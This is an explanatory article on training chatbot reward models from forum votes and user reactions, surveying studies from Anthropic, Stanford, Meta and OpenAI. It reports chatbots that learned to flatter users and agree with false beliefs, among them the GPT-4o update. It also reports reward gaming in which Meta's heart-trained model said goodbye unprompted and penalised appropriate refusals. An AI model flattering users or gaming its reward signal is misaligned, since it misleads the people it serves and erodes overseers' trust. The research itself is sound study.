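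The slower growth, whose cause is unknown, means that a developer can't assume votes from AI agents behave like votes from people. The agents may not be independent of one another, either. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A score of +40 on Moltbook could therefore come from 40 agents belonging to one person.

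## Reward models trained on forum votes

Developers usually test a vote-trained reward model on pairs of texts held back from training, counting how often it gives the higher-scoring text the higher reward. This measures how well the model predicts the score. To learn whether it predicts what people prefer, they have to compare its choices with those of people who judged both texts. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

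### Votes as preparation

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic used forum votes to train a language model before its final training on a small set of better preference data. This extra stage followed ordinary language-model training and used 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and 1.1 million pairs from Reddit. It also used 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages, each showing a passage before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism.

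Askell and colleagues treated the Reddit comment with more upvotes as the better one. For Stack Exchange, they scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it, and paired answers with different scores. If the answers at 41, 12 and 11 in the earlier thread had no downvotes, they would score 5, 4 and 4, so the answers at 12 and 11 would not form a pair. If the asker had accepted the answer at 11, it would also score 5, beating the answer at 12 and tying with the one at 41.

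The final training used several small datasets, including commonsense questions, moral judgments and people's choices between two summaries. When trained on only 500 pairs of this data, models with more than about a billion parameters did much better if they had gone through the extra stage. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs, and small models did not seem to benefit.

Votes probably don't account for all of the benefit, since the Wikipedia pairs also helped and involved no votes. Askell and colleagues also tried replacing the lower-voted Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model. This worked even better for the commonsense questions and slightly better for the summaries, possibly because both datasets contain model-written text.

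Training the model only to predict the labels typically made it perform worse than if the stage had been skipped. The stage helped when the model also learned to imitate the better text in each pair, although imitation alone had almost no effect. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on the labels learns trivial features such as length.

Models also did better when they learned that one text in each pair was "good" and the other "bad", as two separate facts, than when they learned the exact order of the texts. On average, this raised final accuracy by 5 points with 500 pairs of final training data and by 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues think that a model which has learned a detailed ranking must unlearn it when the final data rank things differently. They tested this with an invented ranking of 676 two-letter symbols. Models that first learned a slightly scrambled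 version of the ranking then learned the true one quickly, but models that first learned a heavily scrambled version did worse than models with no earlier training. Models that first learned good-or-bad labels did about as well as those that first learned a moderately scrambled ranking.

### When the later comment has the higher score

SHP gives votes a bigger role, because its labels are meant for training reward models directly. The Stanford researchers who built it collected about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits (Reddit's individual forums), on subjects from baking to legal advice. They knew that early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, and argued that scores alone are therefore not enough to infer a preference. So they kept a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one. (The selection rule on the dataset's web page has the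 order backwards, but the page's introduction and its definition of the time difference both put the preferred comment later.)

When a comment outscores one posted earlier, this shows that readers liked it more only if it didn't also get more exposure or turnout, because the net score depends on those too. The later comment may have had more of either despite its late start.

Suppose someone posts answer B, and someone else posts answer A five minutes later. If 30 people read the thread in those five minutes and 6,000 read it afterwards, B's extra audience is only half a percent of A's potential audience. SHP has no minimum gap between comments, so it can include pairs posted seconds apart.

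Reddit's ranking can then give A the larger audience. Suppose 5% of the people who see each answer vote on it, and the approval share is 70% for A and 80% for B. B's first two votes are one upvote and one downvote. The next voter upvotes A, which moves above B. If all 6,000 later readers see A but only 2,000 scroll down to B, A gains about 120 points and B about 60. SHP would label A "preferred", even though B has the higher approval share.

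A would also score higher than B if both answers had the same audience and B kept its higher approval share, but more than one and a half times as many of A's readers voted as B's. A joke or a provocative opening might draw enough extra votes.

The rule still helps if head starts cause most of the errors. Suppose the earlier comment finishes ahead 90% of the time when it is the better one and 50% of the time when it is the worse one. If each comment is equally likely to be better, labels from all the pairs are right 70% of the time, but labels from the pairs SHP keeps, in which the later comment finishes ahead, are right 83% of the time. If instead the better comment finishes ahead 70% of the time regardless of which came first, SHP's rule discards half the pairs, and the remaining labels are still right only 70% of the time. The Stack Exchange evidence suggests that head starts matter, so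 SHP's labels are probably better than plain net-score labels, but nobody can tell by how much from the scores and times alone.

Under this rule, the preferred comment is always the later one (or was posted in the same second), so a model could predict the labels by inferring from the text which comment came later. Late commenters may write "as others have said" or correct an earlier answer. A reward model could learn to reward such wording, which doesn't help someone asking a chatbot a question.

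DialogRPT, a set of reply-ranking models that Microsoft researchers released in 2020, instead pairs Reddit replies posted close together in time. Either the earlier or the later reply can have the higher score, so lateness is a much weaker clue to which one users preferred. This removes most of the earlier reply's head start, but the site's ranking can still give one reply a bigger audience, even when the two are posted only five minutes apart, as answers A and B were.

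SHP also excludes comments with a score below 2, so every comment has at least one net upvote from someone other than its author. This removes comments that nobody voted on and comments that readers disliked. A model trained on SHP therefore learns to choose between comments that readers approved of, with no examples of those they rejected. The cutoff still allows pairs with close scores, such as 3 and 2.

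### What 73% accuracy means

According to the Stanford researchers, a model trained on all of SHP should pick the higher-scoring comment in 72–73% of held-out pairs, and in 65–80% on individual subreddits. They released two such models, which they also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The 3-billion-parameter model got 72.8% and the 780-million-parameter model got 72.0%, so nearly quadrupling the size made little difference.

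All these figures measure how well a model predicts scores. The experts in the earlier study of Reddit answers chose the more upvoted answer 62.4% of the time. If a model matches the votes 73% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with what experts think, it will match an expert's choice

0.73 × 0.624 + 0.27 × 0.376 = 0.557

or about 56% of the time. The true figure could be higher. A model can't predict from the text that a comment got lucky, so many of its "mistakes" may be pairs in which the worse comment won by chance. In that case it would be a better guide to preference than the labels it learned from. It could also be a worse guide, if it has learned what makes a comment popular for other reasons. Accuracy on votes is the same in both cases.

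The Stanford researchers warn that SHP's labels may differ from the result of independent votes because voters can see the scores, a problem they credit Stoddard for raising. They add that models trained on these labels may not work as well where people judge without seeing a score, and that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

One suggested filter keeps only training pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, with no more than five pairs from any post. On cooking questions, this improved accuracy on test pairs with score ratios below 3.5, with no real loss elsewhere. But the test also used votes as the right answer. The filter also treats scores of 4 and 2 the same as 400 and 200, although the first pair could come from just four voters.

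A model trained on votes from one subreddit, such as r/askculinary, does poorly at predicting votes on an unrelated one, such as r/askcarguys. Part of what it learns must therefore be specific to the forum, such as its subject matter, its members' tastes or their voting habits. ComPO, a 2024 method for training language models on Reddit preferences, uses these differences by giving the model the subreddit's name along with the question. The same answer can then count as good in one community and bad in another, which is useful if the chatbot can identify which community its user resembles. But the subreddit's name could also help a model predict scores for reasons that have little to do with taste, such as how often people there upvote jokes.

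### An upvote-only model on chatbot answers

Reward models have to score text written by chatbots, but almost all forum votes are on text written by people. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model trained on forum votes can score chatbot answers. They trained a small model, with about 220 million parameters, on upvotes from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. Then they had different chatbots answer 500 difficult questions, such as how deforestation affects animals, and asked at least three people to compare each pair of answers.

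The upvote-only model agreed with the majority of these people 38.3% of the time. It did worst on the easiest comparison, GPT-4 against ChatGPT. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 94% of pairs, but the model agreed with them in only 28%. Random guessing would have agreed about 50% of the time, so the model had evidently learned something that led it to favor the chatbot answers people liked less.

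It did slightly better on an existing set of 17,622 answer pairs from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web, matching people's choices 51.1% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have matched them 56.7% of the time.

Yet the votes were a reasonable guide to answers written by people. When Rosset and colleagues asked annotators to compare the most upvoted answer to a question with the worst one, the annotators preferred the most upvoted answer in 79.1% of 134 pairs. This may be close to the highest rate these annotators could have produced, because they preferred the most upvoted answer only 73.9% of the time when the alternative was an answer to a different, related question.

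Rosset and colleagues think the model failed partly because chatbots write in a different style from Stack Exchange users. Their attempts to fix it support this explanation, since the big improvement came only when the training data included chatbot text. They first added pairs of human-written answers that taught the model to prefer an answer to the question over an answer to a related one, and agreement fell to 34.2%. Next they added pairs of ChatGPT answers in which the better one drew on web sources, and agreement rose to 56.5%. With all their extra pairs, including some with deliberately corrupted facts, it reached 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%.

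### Fifteen million pairs

*WorldPM* suggests that a larger model trained only on votes for human answers can learn to judge chatbot answers too. Wang and colleagues first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources. They compared the results on tests including Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers, and RewardBench, a broad test for reward models.

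| Training votes | Users' choices on Chatbot Arena | Correct answer over incorrect one | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Its mathematics site only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |

Unlike Rosset and colleagues' upvote-only model, all four models predicted people's choices between chatbot answers better than chance. The four models are about thirty times as large, which may be the main reason, though the questions and training methods also differed. A small model may have to rely on style because it can't follow the content as a larger one can.

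The reward model trained on Stack Exchange as a whole beat the Quora and Reddit models in every column. The Reddit model was better than the Quora model at recognizing correct answers but worse at predicting people's choices. The comparison can't show that Stack Exchange's voting rules are the reason for its lead, because the sites' texts also differ. Wang and colleagues credit Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. They count the asker's acceptance of an answer as an extra upvote and describe no adjustment for when each answer was posted.

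The mathematics result may differ from the SHP result, where a model trained on cooking was poor at cars, because the two studies tested different tasks. The SHP study tested how well models predicted another forum's votes, while Wang and colleagues tested judgments about chatbot answers. Votes may reflect general quality as well as local tastes and habits. If so, the general part would help on any subject, and the local part would help only in predicting votes on the same forum.

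Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The results depended on the kind of test:

- At detecting flawed answers, such as those with inserted factual errors or those that wandered off topic, models of every size improved steadily with more data.
- On six tests with objectively right answers, in areas such as coding, mathematics and science, the 1.5-billion model improved on none. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The 72-billion model improved on all six.
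- At matching subjective preferences, no model kept improving with more data, and some got worse. This was true for Chatbot Arena users' choices, trained annotators' ratings and GPT-4's judgments.

So more votes made the models better at recognizing good answers, but no better at predicting which answer people would choose. A model can correctly identify the better answer and still fail to predict the person's choice. In one pair from Chatbot Arena, a user asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. It doesn't, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The user chose an answer with a false proof that it does. The vote-trained model gave the higher reward to the answer with the counterexample, which counted as an error on the test.

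Wang and colleagues attribute this result mainly to style. Early in training, their model picked the higher-voted answer about 82% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. The second figure rose with more data as the model relied less on length. Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 seem to like long, heavily formatted answers, so a model that stops favoring such answers will match their choices less often.

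Length and formatting can't fully explain why more votes didn't improve the results. Adjusting for them made little difference on the trained annotators' ratings, where more votes still didn't help. On Chatbot Arena, the adjustment put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion one, but neither improved with more data. Wang and colleagues call this an open question. One possibility is that Stack Exchange voters and chatbot users want different things, in which case collecting more votes won't help.

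Training on votes first still helped, as it had for Askell and colleagues. It raised the 72-billion-parameter model's agreement with Chatbot Arena users from 64.8% to 66.7% when the next step used about 7,000 direct comparisons, and from 68.1% to 68.9% when it used 800,000. Training on the 800,000 comparisons alone therefore produced higher agreement than training on 15 million vote-based pairs and then the smaller set.

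### Close votes and wide margins

If a lead of one or two votes is mostly luck, answer pairs with wider leads should make better training data. Wang and colleagues tested this by grouping Stack Exchange pairs by the lead in net score and training a separate model on each group.

| Lead in net score | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1% | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| 3–5 | 62.6% | 84.2% | 73.6% |
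| 6–10 | 62.3% | 85.5% | 73.2% |
| 11 or more | 62.5% | 85.2% | 71.1% |

Wider leads helped on RewardBench, hurt on RM-Bench (another test for reward models) and made no difference in predicting people's choices. Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the lead doesn't matter.

Players of the Reddit image game agreed with the scores far more often when the two images' scores were far apart. But a wide gap in scores on Stack Exchange may only mean that the question was popular.

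A model can also learn the right order from unreliable labels, as long as the better kind of answer wins most pairs. Less reliable labels only narrow the gap between the rewards, and the tests in the table don't measure that gap. Dropping close pairs should help more when a developer has little data, or when luck isn't the only problem. For example, if one kind of answer systematically gets more exposure, a wide lead may be more misleading than a narrow one.

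Wang and colleagues also tried to remove unreliable votes by discarding every pair whose label differed from an existing reward model's ranking. For Quora, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4%. For Stack Exchange, accuracy rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%, which suggests that its labels were better to begin with.

Wang and colleagues then trained models on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs alone. One of these models was right only 20.3% of the time on RewardBench, so reversing all its choices would have made it right 79.7% of the time. They took this as a sign that the discarded votes reflect genuine preferences rather than noise.

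But the same thing would happen if the labels were random. About half of them would agree with the existing reward model by chance. A model trained on that half would learn the existing model's judgments, and a model trained on the other half would learn the reverse. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between voters who want something different and votes that went the other way by chance. Wang and colleagues would need new people to judge the discarded pairs to tell the two apart.

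### Votes on stories, jokes and mathematics

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied vote prediction to subjects where good work is hard to define. Its dataset, from October 2026, covers 2.8 million texts and includes votes on stories in r/WritingPrompts, jokes in r/Jokes and answers on Stack Exchange's mathematics site. The researchers compared a model trained directly on the texts with one that could use only written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud. If the first predicts better, they argue, people may share preferences they can't put into words.

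For stories, Spangher and colleagues measured the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring story above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Guessing would score 50%, the written criteria reached about 67%, and the full model reached 79%. They then adjusted for features that predicted votes but that they considered irrelevant to quality, and the full model fell towards 73%. So a good part of its lead over the written criteria came from those features.

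For jokes, the written criteria accounted for about 85% of the full model's advantage over guessing. One of the two strongest criteria was "virality/shareability", which ranked ahead of whether the joke had a good twist. Judging whether a joke will spread means forecasting its popularity, so this criterion helps predict a vote total.

On the mathematics site, the full model picked a highly voted answer only 1.4 percentage points more often than the written criteria did, compared with 6.1 points for stories. In a related test, programs that checked formulas and proofs barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, and written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, predicted it better.

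Spangher and colleagues conclude that the full model matches human preferences more closely than written criteria do. For these tasks, "human preferences" means recorded votes. They describe their labels as "never a judgment we commissioned" and see this as a strength, because votes reflect choices that communities actually made. They also list weaknesses in each task, including exposure effects for both stories and mathematics answers.

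Spangher and colleagues also found that the gap between the full model and the written criteria tends to be wider when more people judge. They relate this to the idea that large groups develop norms nobody can fully state. But judgments by large crowds are often vote totals, which are especially open to exposure and social influence, and a model trained on the text could pick up traces of both. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for dozens of possible distortions, so some of it may well be shared taste. A more direct test would be to find pairs of stories that the two models rank in opposite orders and ask people who can't see the scores which they prefer.

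## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Reactions to a chatbot's replies avoid two of the problems with forum scores. Normally only one person sees each reply, so exposure is equal, and that person can't see anyone else's votes. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on users' reactions, and their experience shows what can still go wrong when people choose whether to react.

### Hearts on Meta AI

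*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's AI chatbot in which users could press and hold on a reply to give it a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies. Since a heart can only be positive, the approval share is always 100%, and the earlier formula for the expected score reduces to turnout. A user who gives no heart, like one who doesn't vote, may feel anything from hatred to mild liking.

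Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. Given a random reply with a heart and a random one without, both from later conversations, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used rewards based on expert annotators' judgments, with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The predicted chance of a heart had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and tested each on at least a million prompts.

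| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though the same person can send many.

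Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages aren't meaningful because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores have meaning. A loss of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 52% of the time, and a loss of 0.25 means about 56%. Some of this loss may have occurred because adding a heart reward with a weight of 0.3 cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%. That could have hurt helpfulness even if hearts perfectly measured what people want.

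### Predicting hearts and measuring preference

Before the live test, Han and colleagues checked whether their reward model could forecast hearts for new chatbots. They used it to score the replies of ten earlier versions to the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between a version's average score and the change in how often it received hearts in live tests was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but the correlation is strong evidence that the model could forecast which version would get more hearts.

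They also found that for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies to which new users gave hearts on their first day, the odds that those users were still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often. In the live test, the version with the most hearts raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points, so even if hearts caused people to return, the odds would rise by only about 0.02%.

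A model can predict hearts well and still reward the wrong behavior. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the training data, the chatbot usually said goodbye because the user was leaving. After training on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Another user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the largest heart reward said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

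The word "bye" can't explain most of the increase in hearts. Even if the extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about 2 points of the 28% increase. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and that hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Many users may have liked the new tone. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

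A separate experiment tested whether reactions are less useful because users judge one reply at a time. The researchers took a dataset in which annotators had compared pairs of replies, and kept only one reply from each pair, labeled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at predicting annotators' choices than one trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging for forum data too, since forum users also vote on one item at a time. However, the annotators had seen both replies and had to choose, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of turnout.

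### A later project at Meta

Another Meta team reached a less favorable conclusion about training on reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that models of user reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards, for several reasons:

- Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but gave one when it delivered the final answer. The models therefore favored long answers over useful questions.
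- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognizing the activity instead of judging the reply.
- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

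The first two problems concern how many users vote. A clarifying question may be what the user needs, but few people upvote one.

Nie and colleagues used annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They used predicted thumbs-up only to help choose which replies to include in the training data. Seven of the eight versions they released to the public increased both the number of people who used the characters and how much those people used them.

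Version 12 was the exception. A reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but use among active users fell by 2.9%. This shows that a reward model's forecasts can become unreliable once a chatbot has been trained heavily on them. It doesn't show that thumbs are worse than comparisons, because that reward model was itself trained on annotators' comparisons. The ten versions behind the 0.95 correlation were not trained on predicted hearts, so that figure can't rule out the same problem. In the two versions that were, the average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, compared with live increases of 9.7% and 28%, though the differences are within the margin of error.

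### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

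According to the second post, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have contributed to the flattery. The company believed the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable replies, "likely amplifying the shift we saw".

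OpenAI's post establishes that the company trained on thumbs ratings and considered them a likely contributor to the flattery, but not how much they contributed. It gives no weights and no rates of flattery with and without the thumbs reward. If the main problem was that the primary reward had become weaker, a different new reward might have done similar damage. Memory is also a plausible contributor. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

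*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), puts more of the blame on users' reactions. It reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. But it also reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was itself too flattering, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged. The reward that OpenAI added in April can't explain the March version's flattery. Earlier training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might, since the first post describes such feedback as a regular part of how the company shapes its models.

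OpenAI released the update after live tests in which users seemed to like it, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that these users were more likely to return daily. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions. A test of whether users like a chatbot's replies is unlikely to catch a problem caused by training the chatbot to be liked.

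### How training enlarges a small tilt

Even a weak preference for flattery in feedback can produce a flattering chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens when a user states a false belief and the chatbot can either agree or correct it.

In the simplest case, all agreeing replies get one reward and all correcting replies get another. Let d be the lead in reward for agreeing, and let k measure how strongly training favors high rewards over staying close to the original chatbot. Then

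odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(k × d)

Suppose that raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, d is 0.2. If the original chatbot agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25, and training changes them as follows:

| k | Chance of agreeing after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
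| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. If raters slightly favor corrections instead, training will make the chatbot agree with false beliefs less often. Training has little to amplify if the original chatbot almost never agrees with a false belief.

When rewards vary within each group, Shapira and colleagues prove that training's effect on the chance of agreeing depends on the average of exp(k × reward) in each group. The result of strong training therefore depends heavily on the few replies with the highest rewards. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies get 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, gets 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, and mild training (k = 0.5) lowers the chance of agreeing from 20% to 17%. Strong training (k = 2) raises it to 58%. A developer who tested only mild training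 would conclude that the reward discourages flattery.

To see how common such tilts are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. With best-of-N sampling, a larger N increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. These reward models had not been trained on thumbs or hearts specifically, but the theorem applies to any reward.

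They also propose correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the simplest case above, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the tilt exactly. Such agreement is hard to detect reliably, especially when a reply only hints at it.

### How much people favor agreement

Evidence that human feedback favors agreement with the user is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used an AI grader to measure how strongly replies agreed with the user in three datasets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people preferred the reply that agreed more in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Much of this preference was harmless, because the gap was often largest where the user was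 right.

But when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the lead was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favor agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they are more likely to hold the belief it expresses. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, though the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and raters. If the conjecture is right, hearts and thumbs are especially prone to this bias, because they almost always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

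Experiments on personal advice also found a preference for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or one more willing to disagree. People who used the flattering chatbot rated its replies about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

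Direct comparison doesn't necessarily remove this preference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that the chatbot they chose gave the most useful advice. So turnout is only part of the problem with reactions, because even when everyone has to choose, some people may prefer a chatbot for reasons other than the quality of its help.

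Anthropic's data raise a similar concern about short-term approval. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Some users who sent personal messages written by the chatbot soon regretted it. A thumbs-up given before sending would have recorded only their initial approval. Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI, in which case the users may be getting what they want.

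### Learning from what users write

Results are more encouraging when developers use people's written responses to a reply. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took complaints and corrections from real conversations and asked two models to improve the original replies, with and without seeing the feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% with the feedback and 26% without it.

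An AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, but on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. In a cleaner test, where the researchers had planted the errors, feedback also raised the success rate, from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

AI judges often missed these gains. In real conversations where only the reply written with feedback fixed the problem, a judge comparing the two replies chose that one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Developers who rely on such judges could wrongly conclude that user feedback is useless.

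Two other projects trained models on users' messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares a model's original reply with the one it would have written after seeing the user's next message, then trains the model on the difference. This improved instruction following on standard tests without harming other abilities. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from training on written feedback and users' earlier conversations.

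Users can explain in a message what was wrong with a response, while a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the response was false or true but unwelcome. Written feedback still comes only from people who bother to write it, and much of it applies only to the person who wrote it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which was about 48% of the negative feedback they found. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, didn't qualify. Forum replies may contain similar information, but a net score leaves it out.

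### From private reactions to public scores

The turnout problem also applies directly to forums, where a joke may have the same advantage over a careful answer that a farewell has over a useful question. But the forum-trained models described earlier learned from different text, so they won't necessarily pick up the same habits.

The same amplification math applies here, and vote totals can make the effect stronger. In the earlier imaginary forum with 101 voters per pair, a 55–45 preference produced a reward gap of 1.7, compared with 0.2 when each label comes from one rater. If that preference were for agreeing with a false belief, training with k = 1 would raise the chance of agreement from 20% to 58% using vote totals, but only to 23% using single-rater labels.

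The tendency to flatter the person asking probably carries over less to forum votes, because most voters didn't write the question and have no personal reason to want its author praised. Cheng and colleagues gave chatbots 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the author at fault in every post, but the chatbots said on average that the author was not at fault in 51% of them. The verdicts show that voters are willing to tell people they are wrong, though not that Reddit is usually harsher than a chatbot, since the researchers chose only posts with harsh verdicts. Voters can still reward agreement with their own views, as they did on r/unpopularopinion, so a reward model trained on their votes might favor a community's opinions over the user's.

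Forum totals have the advantage of combining many people's votes, while a heart is one person's reaction at one moment. But forum voters influence one another, and Meta's and OpenAI's experience can't show how large that effect is, because their users reacted in private.

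## Other ways of combining votes, compared

Instead of using the net score, a developer could apply a different formula to the same votes, ask people a different question, or look for answers that appeal to people who usually disagree. Each alternative fixes a problem with the net score, but most need data that forums don't publish.

### Approval share and the Wilson lower bound

The approval share estimates how likely the next voter is to upvote. Posts A and B both have a net score of +40, but their approval shares are 55% and 90%. On average, the share stays the same when a post reaches more people with the same tastes. However, it requires separate totals for upvotes and downvotes, and it is unreliable for items with few votes.

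Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, proposed a more cautious score, which has since caught on at Reddit, Yelp and Digg. It is the bottom of a confidence interval for the approval share, calculated with a formula that Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927. If n is the number of votes and a is the approval share, the score is

(a + z²/2n − z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives about 0.50 for Post A and 0.79 for Post B. An answer with one upvote and no downvotes gets only 0.21, well below the 0.88 for an answer with 900 upvotes and 100 downvotes.

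The lower bound still depends on exposure, because the interval narrows as votes accumulate. If Post B had reached 200 people instead of 1,000, with the same turnout and approval share, it would have 9 upvotes and 1 downvote, for a score of 0.60. A post with 650 upvotes and 350 downvotes would rank above it, at 0.62. This caution suits a website that wants to keep bad items off the top of the page. It suits preference labels less well, because a developer wants to know which answer people like more, not which one has more votes.

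Miller (2012), in *Bayesian Average Ratings*, later recommended a Bayesian approach as more flexible. One simple version starts every item with a few imaginary votes, such as two up and two down. Post B then gets 79% with 200 viewers and 87% with 1,000, while the post with 650 upvotes gets 65% and still ranks below Post B. The imaginary votes pull items with few real votes towards the middle instead of the bottom. Neither formula uses information about people who saw a post and didn't vote.

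### Correcting for exposure

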